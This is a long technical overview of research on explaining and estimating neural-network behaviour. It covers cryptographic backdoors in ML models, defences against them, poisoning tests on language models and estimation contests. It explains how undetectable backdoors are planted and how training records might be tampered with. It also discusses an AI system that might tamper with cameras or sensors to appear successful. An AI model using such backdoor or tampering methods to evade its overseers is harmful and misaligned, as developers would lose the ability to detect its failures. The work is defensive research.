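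Suppose one program always outputs "safe", and another outputs "safe" on every input except one secret string of 100 bits. Under standard assumptions, an attacker can choose the secret so that nobody can efficiently tell the obfuscated versions of these two programs apart. If an efficient search could read the first program's obfuscated code and find a conclusive reason why it is always safe, it would tell the two apart, because the second program has no such reason. So no efficient search can find this reason, even though it exists and is short. It consists of the original program and the random numbers the obfuscator used, and anyone who has both can rerun the obfuscator and check that the result matches.

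Obfuscation therefore doesn't contradict the no-coincidence principle, but it shows that an explanation can exist without being findable. In its 2026 overview, the Alignment Research Center concludes that if someone could obfuscate a model's weights this way, standard analysis of the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case.

ARC's estimator can work without a conclusive reason, though, because treating the two programs as alike would put its estimate of the average failure rate off by only 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The danger is that someone might supply the secret string on purpose. ARC's post on sampling gives the example of a model that acts catastrophically when given the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Developers would want to remove this behavior even if they couldn't factor the number and so could never trigger the behavior in a test.

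### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave on inputs containing a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank can test the model's accuracy on past applications, but the company wants to keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount.

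One method uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The company adds a signature checker to the loan program, which treats part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. Ordinary applications almost never contain a valid signature. When one does, the checker overrides the original program and approves the loan. The method works for any training procedure, provided that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). Without the key, nobody can efficiently find an application on which the altered program differs from the original, even with full access to the weights. However, someone who inspects the weights may notice the checker, because the method isn't designed to hide it.

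Goldwasser and colleagues' other main method hides the backdoor from people who can read the weights. It applies to networks of the form

output = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)),

where x is the input. The vectors gᵢ and the shifts bᵢ are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the weights wᵢ. The company secretly draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, so that for some secret vector k, every gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign and flips the decision. Distinguishing these gᵢ from ordinary random vectors would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are infeasible.

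This method uses networks with only one hidden layer, and developers normally go on to train all the layers. Anyone who sees an application before and after the company alters it can subtract one from the other to get the key. Later work found that outsiders could efficiently produce stronger manipulations than the key allows, so the key gave the company no real advantage.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) removes some of these limits. The networks can have many layers, but the first must be a frozen random matrix that compresses n numbers into m. The remaining layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. The trainer obtains a secret vector z. Adding z to any input barely changes the output, even though the new input may be very different from the original.

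The trainer's advantage over any efficient outsider grows roughly as 2^(n/m). If the first layer compresses its input a hundredfold, n/m is 100 and the advantage is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, before dividing by much smaller factors. The backdoored and honest networks differ statistically by about √(m/n), or 0.1 in this case, leaving out slowly growing factors. This difference limits how well any test can tell the networks apart, even with unlimited computing power.

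The honest networks also contain pairs of very different inputs with nearly equal outputs. Some such pairs must exist because the networks map so many possible inputs into so few dimensions, but under standard assumptions no efficient algorithm can find them. A network can therefore contain structure that nobody planted and that can't be found efficiently. These pairs are too rare to affect an estimate of average behavior, but they would matter to someone trying to rule out every possible manipulation.

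Cryptographers have also used iO to plant backdoors in a wider range of networks, including language models. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that this method is far from practical and requires even the networks without backdoors to contain obfuscated circuits. A developer who found one in a normal model would have good reason to be suspicious.

### Defending against a backdoor

These results concern whether anyone can detect a backdoor by examining the model. A defender has an easier task if it only has to flag a suspicious input when one arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game:

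1. The attacker chooses a function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that differs from f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and has to say which.

The defender can read the complete function. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could swap the roles of the two functions, and the defender would have no way to tell them apart.

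With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d·ε)),

where Θ(d·ε) means "d·ε times some constant". The number d, called the VC dimension, measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in 10 million, the defender fails about once in 10,000 games, give or take the constant.

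The defender wins by learning a replacement function from a small sample of the suspicious function's outputs. The sample will probably contain no altered outputs, so the replacement predicts what the original function would have done with the input in question. The defender repeats this many times and raises an alarm if the majority prediction differs from the suspicious function's output on that input. The defender can do this efficiently for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples.

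But if iO and one-way functions exist, no efficient defense works for all circuits of reasonable size. In the proof, the attacker starts with an obfuscated function whose outputs look like random bits but depend on a secret key. The attacker then makes a "punctured" copy of the key, which gives the right output everywhere except at the trigger, and fills the gap with the wrong output. Even with the trigger and all the code, the defender can do essentially no better than guess whether the output there is right. The defender could calculate the right output and compare if it had the original key.

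Christiano and colleagues also give an example in which examining the mechanism is faster than learning. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about single bits of the input until it reaches a leaf, which contains the output. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf at depth 40 receives about one input in a trillion, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one input in a billion reaches depth 40 or deeper. A backdoor that affects extremely few inputs has to use a very deep leaf, so the defender only needs to check how deep the given input goes.

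Similar checks fail for other kinds of program. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor that affects only one input in 2ⁿ, where n is the number of input bits. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives every combination of signals at least an eighth of the time, so someone inspecting the gates one by one would find nothing unusual. The rare condition becomes visible only after rewriting the formula, and in a large program people may not know which rewriting to try.

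*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes another option, which is to neutralize a backdoor without finding it. If the correct function is linear, for example, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r. A user can pick r at random and run the model on x + r and r separately, so a trigger in x never reaches the model intact. The technique also works for labels close to certain polynomials and a few other simple functions. It needs no explanation of the model, but whether it extends to functions as complicated as a language model is an open question.

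### Whether watching the training helps

ARC proposes to deal with obfuscation by observing structure as training adds it to the weights. It argues in its overview that extracting everything a model knows is probably infeasible from the finished weights but likely possible from the training process. The overview calls it "very loosely correct" to describe this as training a second model that is known to be honest. The game with the punctured key gives some support to observing training, because everything the defender needs is available while the attacker builds the function and is concealed only in the final step.

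However, watching training closely doesn't reveal Goldwasser and colleagues' hidden vector. The company can run the prescribed algorithm on the bank's own data and disclose every random number it used, and the bank still cannot detect the backdoor. The company cheats only in how it generates the random numbers. In the train-and-explain version, the explaining algorithm receives the same random choices s as the training algorithm, but no information about how they were generated. The guarantee assumes that s is truly random, so it wouldn't apply to this backdoor.

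Tampering of this kind can't make the estimates noticeably worse on questions that developers can check by sampling, because developers would notice the errors. It could still let someone with the key cause failures that the estimates miss. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them jointly so that only one server needs to be honest. A developer training its own model could do this easily. It is much harder when the outside company also provides the expertise, since that company may also choose the algorithm.

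The record of training may also be missing. A company that downloads a model's weights usually doesn't get the data, the code and the order of the examples. If the original developer kept all of these, it could repeat the training exactly and run the explaining algorithm alongside it, though this would require a second training run. Without them, ARC has to analyze the finished weights. Researchers have found a good deal of structure in finished networks, so the task isn't impossible for every model, but ARC loses its answer to the worst case.

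Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their iO construction by itself, but find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in an informal sense. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on what training can hide. If an attacker installs a secret rule only by labeling training examples according to it, the training procedure is by definition an algorithm that learns the rule from labeled examples. A defender with as many labeled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule. It also follows that an attacker can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn.

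Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the models had to output a fixed phrase whenever a sequence satisfied the secret rule. The defender trained a fresh copy of the same starting model to recognize those sequences. The table gives accuracy on new sequences after training with 10,000 triggers, and chance accuracy is 50%.

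| Secret rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| The number in one secret position is at least 512 | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers leaves a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024 | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The attacker's models reached 82–87% accuracy on their training sequences with the hard rule, so they had memorized examples without learning the rule. Three backdoor methods from earlier research gave the same pattern as the easy rule, with the defender's average accuracy within two percentage points of the attacker's.

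This helps defenders, but it has two limits. The defender needs labeled examples of the trigger, which may not exist for a failure that has never occurred. Recovering the rule also produces another neural network that recognizes the trigger, not an explanation in ARC's sense. Christiano and colleagues find it unsatisfying, for learning-based defenses in general, to rely on a second round of learning if a similar process caused the problem.

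Kaneko's result also has implications for models trained to imitate an opaque one. An imitator that learns only from the original model's answers can't learn a rule that is too hard to learn from examples, but it can learn the results of a long search without the search itself. For example, a network that copies a strong chess program's moves could become good at chess after far less computation than the program needed. The record of the network's training would show which moves the program chose, but not how the program discovered that they work.

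The formal conjecture technically covers training that includes an opaque model, because the explaining algorithm can depend on the training algorithm and so can have an explanation of the opaque model built in. But somebody would have to find that explanation first. In practice, ARC would probably also need a record of the opaque model's training, and of the training of any model that it imitated in turn.

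### Explanations that cannot be checked

Even a complete record can lead to an explanation that nobody can confirm from the finished weights, as with the random weights that training kept because they happened to have a high average output. In a numerical version of that example, a network has a million possible inputs and always outputs 0 or 1. Each setting of its weights gives a fresh set of outputs that behave like fair coin flips, so the average output is 50%, give or take about 0.05 percentage points. The training algorithm T tries a million settings and keeps the one with the highest average, typically about 50.24%.

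With time for 100,000 runs, an estimator without an explanation would count the outputs from those runs and assume that the other 900,000 average 50%. Its estimate would be about 0.22 percentage points too low, which is worse than the typical error of 0.16 points from ordinary sampling with the same number of runs.

If the explaining algorithm E records that these weights had the highest average of a million settings, the estimator can calculate that this average should be about 50.24%, which reduces its typical error to about 0.01 points. To check E's record, the estimator would have to run the settings that T discarded, or run this network on nearly all of its inputs.

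In its post on sampling, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives two reasons for accepting such claims. First, E can detect that the weights are unlucky but has no short way to prove it, so requiring proof would rule out a good explanation. Second, the train-and-explain version already guarantees accurate estimates on average over training runs, so the estimator doesn't also have to check each explanation. However, ARC says an explanation should include only oddities that the training process selected for, not ones that arose by accident.

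The extra time needed for checking is feasible in this example, though not for large networks. Twenty bits are enough to identify one of a million settings, so 100,000 runs would become 2 million. With that many runs, the estimator could run the network on every input and would no longer need the claim.

Accepting unchecked claims is reasonable as long as E ran correctly on the real training process. If someone replaced its true claim with the false one that these weights had the *lowest* average, the estimator would return about 49.76%, which is worse than having no explanation. Developers could catch this error by sampling, but they couldn't catch a similar error about a very rare failure that way. They would need to protect the explaining algorithm and its records from tampering, including by AI systems that help run the training. Cryptographic methods can prove that a computation followed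 the rules, but Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing the proof takes considerably more work than the computation itself.

### A short program as the explanation

ARC hopes that a short program could rebuild a structured network. Such a program is easier to check, because the estimator can run it and compare the result with the real weights. ARC calls the program an efficient compression only if it rebuilds the network in time proportional to the network's size. After checking the program, the estimator would analyze it instead of the original weights.

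A string of 1,000 bits, 900 of which are 1s, has structure that allows a shorter description. Its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it, is typically about 470 bits. Nearly all of these bits specify the positions of the 100 zeros, which have no further explanation. Its *sophistication* is the length of only the structural part of the description, roughly "a typical string with 90% ones". Given this part, an estimator can assign each bit a 0.9 probability of being 1 and treat the rest as random. ARC would similarly like to describe an unusual network as a typical member of an unusual family, because its methods work best on typical cases.

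The short recipe for AlphaZero isn't an efficient compression, because following it means repeating the training. ARC's suggested series of longer and faster programs would have to include intermediate steps between this recipe and the finished weights. Saved copies from partway through training couldn't serve as those steps, because a half-trained network has as many parameters as a finished one. A language model's recipe would be longer, because it would also have to include the training text.

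Whether E could find a compression during training depends on what E can see during training. A standard random-number generator can turn a secret 256-bit seed into a million bits that look random. The seed and the generator together compress those bits very well, but finding the seed from the bits alone could take about 2²⁵⁶ tries. Someone who saw the seed at the start can copy it. Similarly, someone who saw the original version of an obfuscated program during training can copy that version.

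But training can also select a network for its behavior without ever explicitly representing the structure that produces it, which leaves E with nothing to copy. Cryptography doesn't settle whether E would still have time to find the compression, because its standard constructions assume that someone knows the secret from the start.

### Telling good mechanisms from bad ones

Christiano's practice case, testing for primes, shows how a search can select for a result without identifying its cause. The full version of his test, called the Fermat test, picks a random number a smaller than n and checks whether aⁿ leaves a remainder of a when divided by n. Most composite numbers that pass for one value of a fail for a second. For example, 341 passes for a = 2 but fails for a = 3. However, a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. It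 passes because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 561 − 1 = 560.

Below one million there are 78,498 primes and only 43 Carmichael numbers, so a number that passes the Fermat test repeatedly is almost certainly prime. But if a program searches for a number greater than 3 that always passes and is divisible by 3, every number it finds will be a Carmichael number. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* compares this to an AI system that searches for actions after which cameras will show smiling people. Keeping people happy corresponds to primes, and tampering with the cameras corresponds to Carmichael numbers. If tampering is easier, a powerful search may find mostly tampering, even though it was rare in the training data.

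Christiano conjectures that whenever two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can produce the same result, an efficient algorithm can tell which one did. This is true for primes. The Miller–Rabin test checks the intermediate steps of the Fermat calculation. For n = 561 and a = 2, the remainder of 2²⁸⁰ is 1 but the remainder of 2¹⁴⁰ is 67, so 67² leaves a remainder of 1. When n is prime, this can happen only if the number being squared leaves a remainder of 1 or n − 1. Since 67 is neither, 561 is composite, even though it passes the Fermat test for a = 2.

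A better test exists, but a program might not be able to find it. People had the Fermat test long before they discovered the stronger ones in the 1970s, and Christiano sees no obvious way to derive a stronger test from it automatically. He would like a general method that needs less additional information than the Fermat test contains, such as a short instruction about which parts of the calculation to randomize. He finds this plausible for another test, which replaces the number *a* in the Fermat test with a simple polynomial. Success would suggest that finding the stronger test need not be harder than finding the original, though gradient descent might still learn one more easily than the other.

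Obfuscation also separates the question of whether a short algorithm exists from the question of whether anyone can find it. If someone obfuscates a program that outputs 1 when condition A or condition B holds, a short algorithm can still tell the two cases apart by checking A and B, but finding those conditions in the obfuscated code may be infeasible. This is consistent with the claim that such an algorithm exists, but it means developers may need the training record to find it.

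Christiano didn't regard the lack of a clear counterexample as strong evidence for his conjecture, partly because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely. The conjecture is also very broad, since it would apply to number theory and physical systems as well as neural networks. He guessed there was perhaps a 20% chance that some formal version is true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering.

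Developers who can't find an explanation may still be able to train a tampering detector from labeled examples, as long as an efficient way to recognize tampering exists. If none exists, even perfect labels won't help, which is why the Alignment Research Center calls this an even deeper problem than eliciting a model's knowledge. The model would predict the camera images correctly without containing any usable answer to whether the people in them were real. Interpretability would also fail, because understanding every step of the calculation wouldn't provide an efficient test.

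The argument depends on the most effective AI systems planning with predictors of this kind, and even then developers would have some options. They could add enough varied sensors that tampering with all of them is harder than doing the task properly. They could also try to show that an AI system can't defeat good sensors by accident, and that one that defeats them deliberately must be able to recognize what it is doing. ARC considers both worth exploring but prefers not to rely on physical defenses alone, because safety would then depend on the defenders staying stronger than AI systems that would tamper with the sensors whenever they could.

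## Estimation problems solved so far

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tested its ideas mainly on mathematical problems that it can analyze on paper. Nearly all the problems it has solved involve random quantities that training has not shaped, so the estimator needs no explanation. These results are evidence that calculation can compete with sampling, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a search can find an explanation. ARC has only partly solved the main problem that does require one, which involves a two-layer network whose second layer is trained.

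### Random half-spaces

A vector v splits n-dimensional space in half, as a line through the center splits a circle. A direction x is in v's half-space if the dot product v·x (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates) is at least zero. Given k random vectors, the problem is to estimate the fraction of directions that lie in all k half-spaces. This fraction is also the probability that a layer of k ReLU neurons with these weights outputs only zeros for a random input direction, so the problem covers a small piece of a neural network.

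If we presume that the half-spaces are independent, the answer is 1/2ᵏ. This is too high or too low depending on how the vectors happen to point. The Alignment Research Center's post on sampling describes an algorithm that corrects for this without testing any directions. Let hₜ(x) be 1 if x is in half-space t and 0 otherwise. The product h₁(x)·h₂(x)·…·hₖ(x) is 1 only where all the half-spaces overlap, so the average of the product is the answer. The algorithm builds an approximation to the product:

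1. Start with the constant 1.
2. Multiply by h₁, then replace the result with the closest polynomial of degree at most d, meaning the one with the smallest average squared difference.
3. Multiply that polynomial by h₂ and again replace the result with the closest polynomial. Repeat for all the other half-spaces.
4. Calculate the exact average of the final polynomial.

Two half-spaces and polynomials of degree 1 are enough to see how this works. To keep the formulas simple, let the coordinates of x follow independent bell curves, which doesn't change the answer because only the direction of x matters. Let v₁ and v₂ have length 1 and dot product ρ. The closest polynomial to h₁ is 1/2 + 0.399(v₁·x), where 0.399 is 1/√(2π). After multiplying by h₂, the average is

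1/4 + ρ/(2π),

while the true answer is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). If the vectors are 60 degrees apart, ρ is 0.5. The algorithm then gives 0.330, compared with a true value of 0.333 and a default estimate of 0.25. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, which makes the approximation even better. In 100 dimensions, ρ is typically about 0.1 in size, and the error is then less than 0.00003.

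More half-spaces and greater accuracy call for a higher degree. ARC uses the largest d for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε², the number of samples it is competing with. For 100 dimensions and 10,000 samples, d is 2. The polynomial then has roughly as many coefficients as sampling has samples, so the algorithm has to find them quickly. A standard method for fitting the polynomial would take about 10,000² = 100 million multiplications for each half-space, whereas sampling takes about 100 × 10,000 = 1 million. ARC avoids this cost by writing the polynomial in terms of Hermite polynomials, a family whose members are uncorrelated with one another when x follows a bell curve. The total running time is then

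O(k(log 1/ε)²/ε²),

compared with O(kn/ε²) for sampling. The algorithm is technically too slow if 1/ε is above 2^√n. In 100 dimensions this happens at about a million samples, leaving aside constant factors.

The accuracy is averaged over random vectors with no preferred direction. ARC believes it can also handle vectors that favor one direction in a simple way, but it has no general solution for vectors with arbitrary correlations between their coordinates.

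### Other random products

The half-space answer is the average of a product of random functions, and the same approach works for other products with enough symmetry. One example is estimating what fraction of all variable settings make a random k-CNF formula true. Such a formula joins many clauses with AND, and each clause joins k conditions with OR.

If k is 3, each clause is true for 7/8 of the settings, so two independent clauses are both true for 49/64, or 76.6%. If the clauses share a variable and the same value of it satisfies both, the correct figure is 25/32, or 78.1%. If opposite values satisfy them, it is 75%. A large formula has many such overlaps, and the algorithm keeps the ones that affect the estimate most.

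ARC also lists the permanent of a random table of +1s and −1s among the problems it has solved. To calculate the permanent of a table with n rows and n columns, we choose one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products for all n! choices. This is a weak test of an estimator because the products are uncorrelated, so their average is usually very close to zero. For n = 10, there are about 3.6 million choices, and always estimating the average as zero gives an expected squared error of about 1/3,600,000. Sampling would need about 3.6 million random choices to do as well.

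ARC has also tried to prove something stronger than the matching sampling principle. The expected squared error of sampling is V/N after N runs, where V is the variance of one run. Summed over every N, this gives V(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator can always keep the total finite, which corresponds to a logarithmic speedup over sampling. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports estimators that keep it finite for several problems, including random k-CNF formulas. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture during a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI.

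The original principle only requires a mechanistic estimator to match sampling, so the counterexample doesn't refute it. But even a logarithmic improvement over sampling is not always possible. The much larger improvements that ARC needs for rare failures must therefore come from the structure of particular networks rather than from a general theorem about all computations.

### Wide random networks

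ARC's most developed result is for multilayer perceptrons with random weights. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies an activation function, such as ReLU, to each result. Wu and colleagues consider networks with n inputs, n neurons in each hidden layer and n outputs. They draw the weights and inputs independently from bell curves with mean 0. The variance is 2/n for the weights and 1 for the inputs.

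The estimator uses the weights of one particular network to estimate the average of each output over all inputs. Most earlier theory of wide random networks fixes the input and averages over the weights, so it describes a typical network rather than the specific one being studied.

Wu and colleagues' method, cumulant propagation, describes the activity of a layer by its cumulants. The first-order cumulant κ(X) is the average of X, and the second-order cumulant κ(X, Y) is the covariance of X and Y. The third-order cumulant is the part of a three-way average that the averages and covariances don't account for:

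E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y, Z) + κ(Y)κ(X, Z) + κ(Z)κ(X, Y) + κ(X, Y, Z).

If several quantities jointly follow a bell curve, all their cumulants from the third order onward are zero. Listing the cumulants up to some order K therefore amounts to starting with a bell curve and adding corrections.

The inputs have simple cumulants: each has variance 1, and all the others are zero. The algorithm then works out the cumulants of each layer from those of the layer before. Multiplying by the weights is the easy step, because it involves only weighted sums. If z₁ = Σ aᵢxᵢ and z₂ = Σ bⱼxⱼ, then

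κ(z₁, z₂) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ κ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

and the higher orders follow the same rule with more sums.

The activation function requires an approximation. The algorithm expands the function in Hermite polynomials and keeps the first few terms. Suppose that z₁ and z₂ follow a joint bell curve, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have covariance ρ. After ReLU, the first two terms give

Cov[ReLU(z₁), ReLU(z₂)] ≈ ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π).

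For ρ = 0.1, the formula gives 0.0258, which is correct to within a millionth. But if both quantities are the same neuron, ρ is 1 and the formula gives 0.330, while the true variance is 0.341. Widening the network reduces the error for pairs of different neurons, whose covariance is typically about 1/√n, but not for a neuron paired with itself. Wu and colleagues therefore separately calculate cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once, by expanding powers of the activation function. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error no longer fell as the networks became wider.

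At the last layer, the first-order cumulants are the estimates. Tracking higher orders makes them more accurate but takes more computation. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 averages, about 65,000 covariances (counting each pair in both orders) and about 17 million third-order cumulants. From the third order onward, a "factorized" version of the algorithm stores the largest table more compactly, which reduces the running time by a factor of about n without changing the answer.

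The main theorem covers networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. As n grows, the basic algorithm achieves an average squared error of O(ε²) in time

O(n²/ε²),

which is also the time that sampling takes. If ε² is at most about 1/n², the factorized version needs only O(n/ε²), so it is faster than sampling by a factor of n. At width 256, that condition corresponds to the accuracy of roughly 65,000 samples, again leaving aside constant factors. The theorem also requires that ε not shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/n. Wu and colleagues expect the proofs to extend to ReLU, which is not a polynomial but which they used in most of their experiments.

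Those experiments covered networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. Running each network on about 17 billion random inputs gave nearly exact answers for comparison. The table compares the factorized algorithm with sampling at width 256, for the same number of arithmetic operations.

| Hidden layers | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better than sampling |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
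| 8 | Worse than sampling once the algorithm tracks fourth-order cumulants |

Part of this advantage could come from comparing the algorithm with a crude kind of sampling, so Wu and colleagues also tried quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than chance would. It improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. Small auxiliary calculations take up most of the algorithm's actual running time, and the comparison leaves them out. The researchers think better programming would fix this problem.

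For ARC's purposes, the results on rare events matter more. Wu and colleagues replaced the final ReLU of a network with a function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of crossing that threshold. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples would take. For probabilities of around one in 570,000, its typical error was less than 30% of the true value. It did better than sampling and three other methods until the probability fell to nearly one in 57 million. Sampling with the same budget would usually produce no such event. ARC hopes for a similar advantage in estimating the probability of catastrophic failures, although here the networks are random and the "failure" is just a large number.

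Wu and colleagues also used the estimator to train a network. They trained a "student" network with eight neurons per layer to reproduce the outputs of a random "teacher" network with 16 per layer. At each step, they estimated the student's average error by cumulant propagation and adjusted its weights to lower the estimate. The student learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary gradient descent on sampled inputs. Other researchers had already used a simpler version of the method, mostly limited to averages and covariances, to train small networks to recognize handwritten digits. Such estimates can therefore guide training at least on a small scale, even though the guarantees apply only to random weights.

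Depth is the main weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, relative to the variance of the output, the squared error is at most

c(L/n)ᴷ,

where L is the number of hidden layers and c depends only on K. With K = 3 and width 256, going from four layers to 32 would raise this limit by a factor of 8³ = 512. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the depth grows without limit, or as the required accuracy increases while the width stays the same.

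### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve on these methods. ARC expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely, but it allowed contestants to use any method (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

Each entry is a program that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of every neuron in the last layer. According to AIcrowd, the organizers compare these estimates with averages over a very large number of samples. An entry's score is its average squared error, reduced if it uses less computation than allowed, and lower scores are better. If an entry exceeds the computation limit on a network, its estimates for that network are replaced with zeros.

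| Round | Neurons per layer | Layers | Operations allowed per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 68 billion |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 272 billion |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 trillion |

If we count one multiplication and one addition per weight, all three limits allow about 65,000 runs of the network. Sampling with that many runs is therefore one natural baseline, and ARC's cumulant propagation is the other.

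In the warm-up round, the leading entries appear to have combined third-order cumulant propagation with small learned networks that corrected its estimates. For Phase 1, which AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced in June with $50,000 in prizes, the organizers made the networks four times deeper. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods on these deeper networks tended to be variations of sampling.

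The contestant jamesrahenry, who surveyed the published methods, describes these variations in *predicting a network without running*. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so the problem reduces to averaging over directions. Several teams replaced random directions with a Kerdock design, a fixed set of 66,048 directions that are spread very evenly. The set has 129 systems of 256 perpendicular axes, with both directions along each axis. One contestant proved that it is within 0.023% of the best possible rule in its class. Other teams saved computation by working out which neurons were almost always on or off and concentrating on the uncertain ones.

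Plain sampling leveled off at a score of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷. An entry by Kellen Heraty that combined a Kerdock design with other techniques scored about 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, according to *A technique census of Phase 1*. Some entries combined sampling with formulas. One of them, described in *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation*, used sampling for the first 31 layers and formulas for the last.

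A Kerdock design can be used without randomness, but it isn't mechanistic in ARC's sense, because it relies on running the network on selected inputs and on the rest behaving similarly, without identifying a reason why they would.

The contest also produced evidence that better approximations alone would not have been enough for cumulant-style formulas to win. One team replaced the approximate quantities in its formulas with their true values, which it could measure because it had generated the networks itself. According to jamesrahenry's survey, a perfect version of the standard method would have come about fifth, and a version that also had the true value of every other statistic the team could name would have roughly tied for second. Two teams found that multiplying the formula's answer by about 0.992 reduced the error threefold, but nobody could explain the number. Such a correction improves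 the score without improving anyone's understanding, and the Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* state that ARC is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or fine-tuned constants.

Each of the 129 systems of axes in the Kerdock design gives its own estimate, and the usual method averages them equally. If someone who knows the right answer chooses the weights instead, the error falls by a factor of five. One team tried to choose weights without knowing the answer, but every method they tried captured only about 1% of that gain. The good weights may not reflect anything that could be found in the network, since they were chosen to fit the answer.

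These results show that ARC doesn't yet have a mechanistic method that matches sampling for deep random networks of moderate width, which should be easier than trained ones. They don't refute the matching sampling principle, because a better method may exist. The disadvantage depends on the network's shape. In jamesrahenry's tests, formulas stopped beating sampling at about 24 layers for networks 64 neurons wide, but only beyond 48 layers for networks 1,024 neurons wide. For Phase 2, which closed on October 17, 2026, the organizers made the networks wider and shallower to give cumulant methods a better chance. The ratio of depth to width was 1 to 64, the same as in Wu and colleagues' successful four-layer experiments.

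The contest may also offer some evidence about automating ARC's research. In nearly all the later Phase 1 write-ups, contestants disclosed that AI agents had run most of the experiments under human direction. One contestant reported never opening a code editor. AI agents can make quick progress on problems with a clear score, but there isn't yet such a well-defined test for finding explanations of trained networks.

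### A network with a trained second layer

*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) compares ARC's plan to a proof by induction. Handling a network with random weights is part of the base case, and keeping the estimate accurate as training changes the weights is the inductive step, which Hilton expects to be much harder. ARC has to be able to estimate the behavior of a random network before it can follow one through training. But the explanation can be empty in all the problems above, so even a perfect solution for random networks would not show whether an explanation can keep up with training.

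ARC's first serious attempt at a trained case is a network with n₀ inputs, one very wide hidden layer of n₁ neurons, and one output. The first layer of weights is random and stays fixed. Gradient descent trains only the second layer, which combines the hidden neurons into

f(x) = Σ vᵢφ(wᵢ·x),

where φ is the activation function, wᵢ contains the fixed weights of hidden neuron i, and vᵢ is its trained weight. The network then applies another activation function to f(x) to get the output.

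ARC first wants an estimator that, given a suitable explanation, matches sampling for any choice of second-layer weights. The estimator still only has to be accurate on average over the random first layer. ARC then wants an algorithm that produces the explanation from a complete record of training, in time proportional to the record's length.

Cumulant propagation can fail on trained networks because it drops high-order cumulants. These are small in a wide random network, where the second-layer weights are independent of the first layer and the complicated effects mostly cancel. Training can produce weights that make the simple effects cancel and the complicated ones add up. For example, f could approximate the product of ten different inputs. This product is uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree nine or lower, so an estimator that kept only low-degree terms would treat f as zero.

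Even knowing the mean and variance of f is not enough. Suppose that f(x) = x₁x₂ and the output is 1 whenever f is above 3. The product has mean 0 and variance 1, like a standard bell curve, but it is above 3 about 1% of the time, compared with about 0.13% for the bell curve. The difference appears in the fourth-order cumulant, which is 0 for the bell curve and 6 for the product.

ARC solves this by putting a description of f in the explanation. It writes f as a sum of Hermite polynomials in the inputs and stores the coefficients in tables, or tensors. The degree-1 table has one number for each input, the degree-2 table one for each pair of inputs, and the degree-3 table one for each triple. The estimator can calculate the cumulants of f from these tables, and then the average output from the cumulants.

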